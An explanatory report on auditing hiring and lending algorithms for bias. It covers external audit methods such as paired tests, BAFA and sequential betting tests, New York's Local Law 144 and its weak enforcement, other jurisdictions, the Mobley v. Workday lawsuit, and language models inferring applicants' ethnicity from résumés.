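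The study can't establish how common these practices are. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks and spoke to nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Interviewees may have made their employers sound more careful than they are, or left out details for legal reasons. The researchers did not inspect any models, so they did not measure whether comparing thousands of candidates reduced disparities more than drop-one did. The finding about examinations rests on people's accounts of their employers' motives, although lawyers, vendors and regulators gave similar accounts. Four of the researchers had already argued for a duty to search. The interviews took place before the 2026 federal retreat from disparate impact rules, so lenders may now do less.

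### Whether developers may use group data

Many lenders separate the people who build models from the people who test them for bias. Only the testers can see customers' race or sex, which is often inferred. In some firms, the modellers can't see the test results either. One engineer described modellers being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it, and another said this separation was part of why they left a job.

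Lenders defend the separation mainly as protection against claims of disparate treatment. Many in the industry believe that using group data to build a model is too close to deciding on the basis of race, even if the finished model doesn't use race as an input. A vendor told the researchers that regulators had not fully approved the newer methods that use such data. Keeping the data away from modellers also prevents them from adding race, or a deliberate substitute for it, to the model.

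The counterargument is that a developer can't reliably reduce a gap without measuring it. Dai and colleagues find that choosing at random among equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than deliberately searching for a fairer one. The finished model can still treat applicants with identical records alike, whatever their groups. Black, Bogen and colleagues reject the view that the law bars all use of group data in development, though their study does not argue the legal point. Some lenders already go further than drop-one. The online lender Upstart promotes adversarial debiasing as its approach on a marketing page, *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*.

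Other lenders have found compromises. At one, the legal team approved an automated search that used group data only to evaluate each finished candidate model, then used the result to guide the next round. Another lender gives modellers a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's group. It limits the number of runs because a modeller with 150 attempts could effectively get around the restriction. The limit also reduces the chance of selecting a model that scored well by luck.

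The legal difference between these compromises and a penalty in training may be smaller than lenders hope. A search that runs for thousands of rounds and rewards small gaps between groups shapes the model to reduce those gaps, as a penalty does. Comparing finished models is still the more cautious option for a US employer, because it keeps group data out of training. Someone outside the modelling team can hold the group data and give the modellers only each model's accuracy and impact ratio.

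## Auditing a deployed system from outside

A regulator, researcher or journalist may want to check the screening model without any control over its training or threshold, and perhaps without the employer's cooperation. An external audit has six steps:

1. The auditor writes down a claim that evidence could refute, such as "the model selects qualified applicants from group A more often than those from group B, by more than 5 percentage points."
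2. The auditor secures access to the system or its records.
3. The auditor builds test cases with known group membership and, if the claim is about errors, known correct answers.
4. The auditor draws a sample from those cases by a random procedure fixed in advance.
5. The auditor runs the sample and estimates the gap with a confidence interval.
6. The report gives the claim, the cases, the interval, and the date and version of the system, because the vendor may change it the next day.

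The second step limits which claims the auditor can test.

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses, and its error rates on a test set | Selection rates among real applicants |
| Decision records | Selection rates and the impact ratio among real applicants, plus error rates if someone has graded them | What the system would have decided if an application had been different |
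| Model internals | Which features the model uses, and its response to any number of test cases | Selection rates among real applicants, and whether this is the model in live use |

### Paired applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a first name. Economists have long tested employers this way, and researchers now do the same with language models that read résumés.

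Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs. The system selects only the version with a group A name in 40 pairs, only the version with a group B name in 15, and both or neither in the other 945. The gap in selection rates is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.9. Two independent random samples of 1,000 applications each, with selection rates near one half, would give a margin of error of 4.4 points. Pairing is more precise because the two versions have identical qualifications.

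If the system always gives the same answer to the same application, the name must have caused the different results in those 55 pairs. (If its answers vary, the auditor also has to submit exact copies and measure how often the answers differ.) But a name can also suggest age, class or nationality, so the auditor should use many names for each group.

A difference of zero between paired applications does not rule out disparity in the system. If the screening model never reads names, both applications in every pair will get the same result, even though the model's impact ratio is 0.56. The disparity comes from proxies such as employment gaps, which the auditor left unchanged.

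The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) sets a person's protected characteristics and listed proxies to the advantaged group's values all at once, scores the record again, and flags the decision if it flips. In a test on census income data, a reviewer who read only the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed people. However, the test counts people as harmed if this change flips their decision from reject to select, so it doesn't independently measure unfairness. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio, but not to the legal standard, because features that Barach had classed as merit still correlated with group membership. Adding those features to the list of proxies would also change applicants' qualifications. For example, replacing an employment gap with two years of work makes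 an applicant more experienced.

### Labelled test sets and Gender Shades

An auditor needs cases with known answers to measure error rates. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. The existing test sets were poorly suited to comparing groups because most of the people in them had lighter skin, about 80% in one set and 86% in another. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set and 7.4% of the second.

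They therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set, or about 270 people.

The services misclassified the gender of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, reports error rates of 34.5% and 0.8% for one of them, Face++. With 270 darker-skinned women in the sample, the margin of error for that group is about 6 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap. The cause is less certain because 86% of the African politicians had darker skin, compared with 3% of the Europeans, so differences between the parliaments' photographs could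 have contributed. South Africa's 437 politicians include both lighter- and darker-skinned people, which allows a comparison within one country.

All three vendors released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that in October 2019 Clarifai, which no earlier study had audited, had larger gaps in gender classification than its audited competitors. This suggests that naming the vendors prompted the improvements, although the vendors weren't chosen at random and might have updated their services anyway.

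The improvement may also have been partly specific to the test. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's services had become much more accurate for darker-skinned women on the original photographs, but on a different set of images both were still least accurate for African-American women. Once a test set is public, vendors can tune their systems to it, so an auditor should keep some cases secret. A fix for one task also may not carry over to another. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that in US government tests of face recognition, which matches faces to identities, false positive rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

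### Decision records and data from users

Decision records show what happened to real applicants, as in the study of pymetrics' hiring models. The auditor should ask for the records of everyone who applied, including anyone screened out by a knock-out question. The audited organisation usually supplies the records, and it may leave some out or supply only totals, as Amsterdam and Meta did.

If the organisation refuses, the auditor can ask users to contribute their own results, but people with a grievance are more likely to take part. Suppose that in both groups, 40% of applicants rejected by the screening model contribute their results, but only 20% of those selected do. The auditor would receive 96 selections and 208 rejections from group A, and 27 selections and 146 rejections from group B. The measured impact ratio would be 0.49 instead of 0.56. Recruiting people before they know their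 results avoids this bias.

### How many cases an audit needs

If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates and m is the margin of error, the number of random cases needed from each group at 95% confidence is

n = (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) × (1.96/m)²

With both rates near one half and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the required sample size is 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)², or 769 cases per group. A margin of 2 points requires 4,802 cases per group.

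These figures are for estimating a gap. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points needs about 1,570 cases per group. Comparing true positive rates takes more applicants because only the qualified ones count. At group B's base rate of 30%, finding 769 qualified people means grading about 2,560 applicants. Sampling each group separately is better when a group is small. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, an auditor sampling at random from ordinary traffic needs about 15,400 applications to get 769 from that group.

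### Querying where plausible models disagree

Random sampling wastes queries on cases whose answers the auditor could have predicted. Suppose an auditor has 100 applications from each group and has already submitted some of them. Of the models that could have produced the answers so far, the one with the largest gap in selection rates would select 48 people from group A and 25 from group B, while the one with the smallest gap would select 48 and 40. The true gap is between 8 and 23 percentage points. If these two models give different answers on only 15 applications, the auditor should submit those next.

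Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, turn this idea into a method for auditing language models, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA). It measures the difference in AUC between two groups:

1. The auditor prepares a large pool of texts with known groups and correct answers, submits a small sample, and records the system's scores.
2. The software trains two surrogates, which are small models that stand in for the audited one. Both must approximately reproduce every recorded score. Training makes the gap as large as possible in one surrogate and as small as possible in the other.
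3. These two gaps form a range. If half its width is within the error the auditor will accept, the audit stops and reports the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, both surrogates score all the remaining texts, and the auditor submits the ones on which their scores differ most.
5. The software adds the new answers and returns to step 2.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a toxic-comment classifier that they had deliberately biased, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The table gives the average number of queries before the mean error fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random within set categories, such as groups.

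| Task and target error | Stratified sampling alone | Stratified sampling with surrogates | BAFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Toxic comments, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Occupations, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Occupations, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

At the stricter target, the surrogates account for most of the saving, and choosing the queries adds to it. The headline saving of 41 times fewer queries for toxic comments is imprecise because the 95% interval for the stratified figure runs from 1,268 to 7,652.

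A mean error of 0.05 is a much weaker guarantee than a 95% margin of 0.05. If errors are normally distributed, a mean error of 0.05 corresponds to a 95% margin of about 0.12, so the 0.02 rows are the better guide for an auditor who wants a margin of 0.05. In the occupation task, the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who always answered "no gap" would have met the 0.05 target.

The researchers knew the true gap, so they could tell when the error had fallen far enough, but a real auditor has to rely on the range from step 3. That range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for toxic comments, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs more from the surrogates. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. BAFA also retrains its surrogates in every round, which takes a lot of computing power, so it makes most sense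 when the interface limits the number of queries or charges a lot for them.

### Several groups and several auditors

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposed a method called ALeBi for comparing selection rates across more than two groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company returns only the differences between its decisions. If it selects the person from group A and rejects those from B and C, the answers are +1 for A against B, +1 for A against C, and 0 for B against C. The average A-against-B answer over random queries equals the difference between the two groups' selection rates. The software keeps a set of possible comparison rules that fit the answers so far, and submits a new query only if those rules predict different answers to it.

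After 1,000 queries on small datasets such as COMPAS, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than direct sampling or model reconstruction. Reconstruction could still reach almost zero error when the true model was among the candidates.

ALeBi is also meant to protect the company's model from copying, because the auditor doesn't see individual decisions. That protection is partial, since an answer of +1 reveals that the company selected the first person and rejected the second. A more robust version submits several similar queries and takes the most common answer. When an attacker tampered with answers with a probability of 0.40, this version's error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. Its guarantee holds only if the probability of tampering is below one half, so it doesn't cover a company that falsifies most of its answers.

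Sometimes no single auditor has enough realistic cases. Hospitals, employers and civil society groups may each hold a few that privacy law prevents them from sharing. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., October 2026) presents AUDITOPUS, in which each auditor queries the system with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases and the number of positive decisions for each of two groups.

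To combine their results, the auditors have to add up the counts rather than average their separate gaps in selection rates. Suppose one auditor finds that the system selects 45 of 90 people from group A and 2 of 10 from group B, and another finds that it selects 1 of 10 from group A and 36 of 90 from group B. Their gaps are +0.30 and −0.30, which average to zero. The combined counts are 46 of 100 and 38 of 100, a gap of 0.08.

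An auditor secretly working for the company could submit false counts. AUDITOPUS therefore works in rounds and compares each auditor's new counts with that auditor's earlier ones. If the new counts are S standard deviations away from what the earlier ones predict, they get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so counts two standard deviations away get one-ninth of the full weight. AUDITOPUS doesn't compare auditors with each other because that would penalize honest auditors whose cases are unusual.

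Biswas and colleagues simulated 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones, using a language model that inferred occupations. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors made the unfair model pass in 97% of runs. With AUDITOPUS they succeeded in 3%, all in the case where the model was already close to passing. But these dishonest auditors changed their counts every round to cancel out the honest results. One who already knew the true gap could submit the same false rates every round, leaving little for the consistency check to detect.

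### Continuous monitoring

A model can become unfair after it passes an audit, so an auditor may want to check it continuously. But repeating an ordinary significance test makes false alarms more likely, just as testing many groups does. If a fair model is tested every month at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a sequential test, which stays valid however often the auditor looks at the results. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model favours one group. For each pair of new decisions, one from each group, the money changes as follows:

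new money = old money × (1 + λ(Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B))

Ŷ is 1 for "select" and 0 for "reject". The auditor fixes λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.4, the money grows by 40% if the model selects only the person from group A, falls by 40% if it selects only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

If both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to 5%. An auditor who raises the alarm at 20 units can therefore check every day without the chance of a false alarm over the whole period exceeding that limit. With the screening model's selection rates of 0.48 and 0.27, this bet would typically reach 20 units after roughly 70 pairs. In practice, the software starts with λ = 0 and adjusts it using earlier results, which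 takes somewhat longer.

To allow a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor subtracts 0.05 from the difference in each bet. Two gamblers, one for each direction of the gap, start with half the money each. The expected time to an alarm is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. A gap of 0.10 therefore takes about four times as long to detect with a tolerance of 0.05 as with none. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is fair, because the gap may be small or there may be too little data.

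Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, insurance and census data. The ordinary tests were faster in only a few cases, and in those cases their false alarm rate was about 50% or more. The betting method also works on data collected for another purpose, if the auditor knows how likely each person was to be included. For example, if a region supplies 40% of the sample but has only 10% of the population, each person from that region gets a weight of one quarter. Data from volunteers rarely meets this condition because each person's likelihood of volunteering is usually unknown.

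An auditor who monitors many groups needs a rule for combining the bets. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares three. With ten groups and a 5% limit on false alarms, the standard rule raises the alarm when any one bet reaches 200 units. The second raises it when the average of the bets reaches 20, and the third when their product does.

If all ten bets stand at 1.4, their product is 29, which raises the alarm, while the other rules are far below their limits. If one bet stands at 250 and the other nine at 0.6, the average is 26 and raises the alarm, but the product is only 2.5. The product is therefore better at detecting a small problem in many groups, while the average is better at detecting a large problem in one. Bharti and colleagues combine the two in a test that does well in both situations. The product is valid only if the groups'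 data are independent, and they aren't if the auditor compares every group with the same people from group A. An alarm also doesn't identify which groups are affected, so the auditor has to test them separately.

### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

A company can behave differently when it knows someone is auditing it. The simplest safeguard is to choose the test cases independently and submit them through ordinary accounts, spread out among normal traffic. The auditor can also collect real users' inputs and the decisions they received, then resubmit those inputs through the audit interface. If the decisions differ more often than the system's normal variation would explain, the audit interface probably isn't running the deployed system.

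Biswas and colleagues list other defences from earlier research, such as checking answers against an independent trusted source. Another is to hide the audit cases in a larger set. The company answers every case in the set, and the auditor uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to read selected answers without revealing which ones.

Cryptography can also tie an audit to a particular model. The company publishes a commitment, which is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and can't later find different weights that match it. The auditor tests the committed model. For each later decision, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the decision from the given input. Anyone can check it without seeing the weights, and a company that had switched to another model could not produce a valid proof.

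Such proofs take a lot of computation for large models. They protect real applicants only if someone checks the proofs for real decisions as well as test cases. They also cover only the model's calculation. An employer could run the committed model faithfully and still use a knock-out question to reject people beforehand, or let recruiters override the results, so the auditor needs records of those steps too.

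## Bias audits required by law and what they have achieved

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using certain hiring software unless they have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published an audit, and most published audits can't show whether the employer's tool disadvantages anyone.

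### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency in charge, defined that phrase narrowly in its 2023 rule. A tool falls under the law only if the employer does one of three things:

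- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- It uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including people's judgement.

The law applies if an employer ranks applicants by a total in which the screening model's score counts for 40%, a work sample for 30% and a phone interview for 30%. If the employer cuts the model's share to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, the law no longer applies, although the model still affects every applicant's rank.

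The job must also be linked to an office in the city, at least part time. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a particular position.

### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio of each category. The categories are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit has 23 impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio. If groups A and B were two of the categories, the screening model's audit would show a ratio of 0.56, and the employer could publish that figure and keep using the model. According to the City of New York's FAQ, the law requires no action whatever the result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

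Some tools only score applicants, and each employer chooses its own cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median of all applicants, then divides it by the highest category's share to get the impact ratio. This can be badly misleading. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 0.33.

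In the rule's worked example, a tool that scores "culture fit", 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, and some categories have four people. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and still report its numbers.

The audit must rely on data from the tool's actual use, unless there is too little for a statistically significant result. In that case the auditor may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. Several employers can share an audit and pool their data, even if they hire for different positions, and this pooling can hide disparities in individual jobs. The city does not allow auditors to infer anyone's race. This avoids the errors of methods such as BISG, but it excludes everyone who didn't state their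 race from the calculation.

The audit doesn't cover age or disability, report error rates, or examine validity, meaning whether the scores predict who does the job well. In a US disparate impact case, it provides evidence for the first step, whether there is a disparity, but not for the second and third, whether the practice is job-related and whether there is a better alternative.

Another weakness of the law is that it defines the audit categories as those that employers must report to the EEOC, and the EEOC voted in December 2026 to end that reporting. A court could decide that the old categories still apply, but the city would be safer listing them in its own rule. The change doesn't affect the impact ratio, which the rule defines in full.

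### Publication, notice and penalties

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of people, rate and impact ratio for each category, and the number of people whose category is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and what the tool assesses, at least ten business days beforehand. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

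The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer with a poor impact ratio may therefore find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish evidence against itself. The vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law, although it may arrange an audit for its customers.

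### How few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

That doesn't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, or may have decided that their recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have emailed their notices, or put the audit on a page that the students missed. Some may have commissioned an audit and chosen not to publish it. An outsider can't distinguish these cases, because an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone. The study calls this "null compliance". As a result, nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance or tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. If employers had to file a short explanation of why their tool is exempt,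 the city could at least check it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool and position. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Auditing the Audits* contrasts this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall in audits, since tracking software doesn't always score people and not every large company hires in New York. Still, only 13 of the 25 reports they found for 2023 had a successor for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures.

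### What the published audits contain

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. If each of an audit's 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Many of the categories are also small. In the rule's example of a selection tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. One more selection would raise their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90.

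All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex. None came from comparing men with women overall.

The bigger problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the most extreme selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. With x unknown applicants:

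lowest rate = selected / (applicants + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the rule's selection example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White ones, an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants had an unknown category. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, though the researchers accept that this assumption is far-fetched. If the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 would be Black, and the ratio would fall to 0.77 if the tool had rejected all 38.

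Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Auditors could narrow this range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which the law doesn't require. If the tool selected 115 of the 250 unknown applicants in the example, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63, because at most 135 of them could be Black applicants it rejected.

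About 16% of the reports used test data, which can make an audit meaningless. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores have the same distribution in every group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for all groups.

Pooling data from several employers makes it hard to tell whose data a report describes. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports seem to share some results. The city permits shared audits, so this isn't necessarily a violation, but a job applicant reading JetBlue's report can't tell how many of the people in it applied to JetBlue.

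Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Suppose three groups have selection rates of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives 0.73, but dividing it by the middle one gives 0.89, which makes the tool appear to meet the four-fifths rule.

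Some companies nevertheless presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, but they have published their data and code, so others can check these findings.

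### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results. These are the Comptroller's assessments, not rulings, and one company may account for several of them.

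The 32 companies were also unusually compliant, because the DCWP took them from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU. The comparison shows that the city's checks missed likely problems, but it does not cover employers that published no audits.

The city relied mainly on complaints, and few people complained. The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. If an employer gives no notice, applicants also can't easily know that a tool has scored them.

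*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's response. The DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, technical help from the city's technology office and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to look for violations nobody had reported, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which performs these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

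The most serious gap is that the DCWP refuses to look for unreported violations, because applicants can't complain about a tool that an employer hides from them. *Null Compliance* argues that the law gives the DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that it does. The Comptroller's reading fits the text better, since the law lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and doesn't require a complaint first.

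The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. In late August, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The city's official record, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, lists the rule with the same effective date. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

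Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the DCWP has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The agency's recent initiatives have focused on algorithms, but also on pricing, subscriptions and other consumer matters.

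### Different duties in other places

Illinois does roughly the opposite. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require them to measure that effect or publish anything about it. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, explains that the act also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups and makes it a civil rights violation not to notify employees that AI is in use. An Illinois employer could therefore be liable for the screening model's disparity without having calculated it, while a New York employer could comply with Local Law 144 by publishing the disparity without reducing it.

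California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, encourage bias testing but do not require it. In a discrimination case, a court may consider whether the employer tested its system, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, so a claimant's lawyer can analyse it.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, with duties for both developers and users of AI that makes important decisions about people. Legislators later postponed it to June 2026. Connecticut's legislature took up an AI bill, SB 5, in 2026. State rules have changed so often that an employer should check the current text before relying on any summary.

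The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk. The developer will have to examine its data for possible bias, take steps to reduce it, document the system and make human oversight possible. An employer that uses the system will have to monitor it and inform applicants. Developers of hiring tools will generally assess their own compliance, and the Act does not require the independent audit or published impact ratios that New York does. The EU has postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

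### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US federal government has moved away from judging systems by their effects. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, on the grounds that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. In its 2026 opinion on Title VII, the Justice Department turned this reasoning into a constitutional argument against the EEOC's guidelines.

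Federal regulators also moved away from disparate impact in lending. In July 2025 the regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for it, which removed a main reason for banks to document searches for fairer models. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau reasoned that the act prohibits discrimination against applicants and contains no language about effects.

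Critics reply that a department's opinion can't repeal the part of Title VII that establishes disparate impact. For lending, they cite 1970s congressional reports that endorsed an effects test by referring to *Griggs*. They also argue that intent is the wrong test for software, because a model can pick up proxies that nobody chose.

The government's concern is strongest where an employer improves its impact ratio by giving groups different cut-offs. It is much weaker where the employer removes a feature that doesn't predict good work, because every applicant then faces the same standard. The doctrine's second and third steps are meant to direct employers towards changes like removing such a feature. With federal agencies withdrawing, private lawsuits have become more important in testing whether those steps have that effect.

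### What *Mobley v. Workday* could add

In the leading US case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software vendor Workday in 2023. He alleges that its tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used them.

Workday's customers made the hiring decisions, so Mobley needed a legal theory under which the vendor could also be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin reasoned that Workday can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to its software the task of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday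 was an employment agency.

In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss additional discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims fall under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. The judge found this argument "odd" for a company based in California, because it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

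At this stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so none of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminate.

The current dispute is about how many people can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved an age discrimination collective action, which people must choose to join, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs now also want nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. These would include everyone affected who doesn't opt out. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and dissolve the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

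Workday argues that the classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" to hundreds of employers over six years, and that it made none of the decisions. The case concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the position, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age collective.

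These are a defendant's arguments, but they raise a real measurement problem. If customers configure the features differently, pooled figures could overstate or understate disparities. The plaintiffs need records showing which features processed each application and what happened to it. A court can order Workday and its customers to produce such records, while Local Law 144 gives applicants only a summary. The lawsuit also covers age and disability, which the city's audits leave out.

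Lin had not ruled on the November requests by the time of that report. If the collective is dissolved, its members could still bring their own cases, but each would have to pay alone for the statistical evidence.

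## Testing and correcting language models that judge people

An employer can also screen applicants with a general-purpose language model such as GPT or Claude, by giving it each résumé with a prompt that asks for "interview" or "reject". The employer can measure gaps between groups as before, but explaining and removing them is harder.

### What changes when the model reads text

An engineer can inspect the screening model's fixed list of features and delete them one by one, but a language model reads the whole résumé, and almost any sentence can reveal a person's group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 100 fictitious résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Language models identified the ethnicity almost every time, and the languages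 listed on the résumé were enough on their own.

Deleting the languages from a résumé would not solve the problem. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney the same language entry and varied only a short passage about community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the right group 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with faint cues their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

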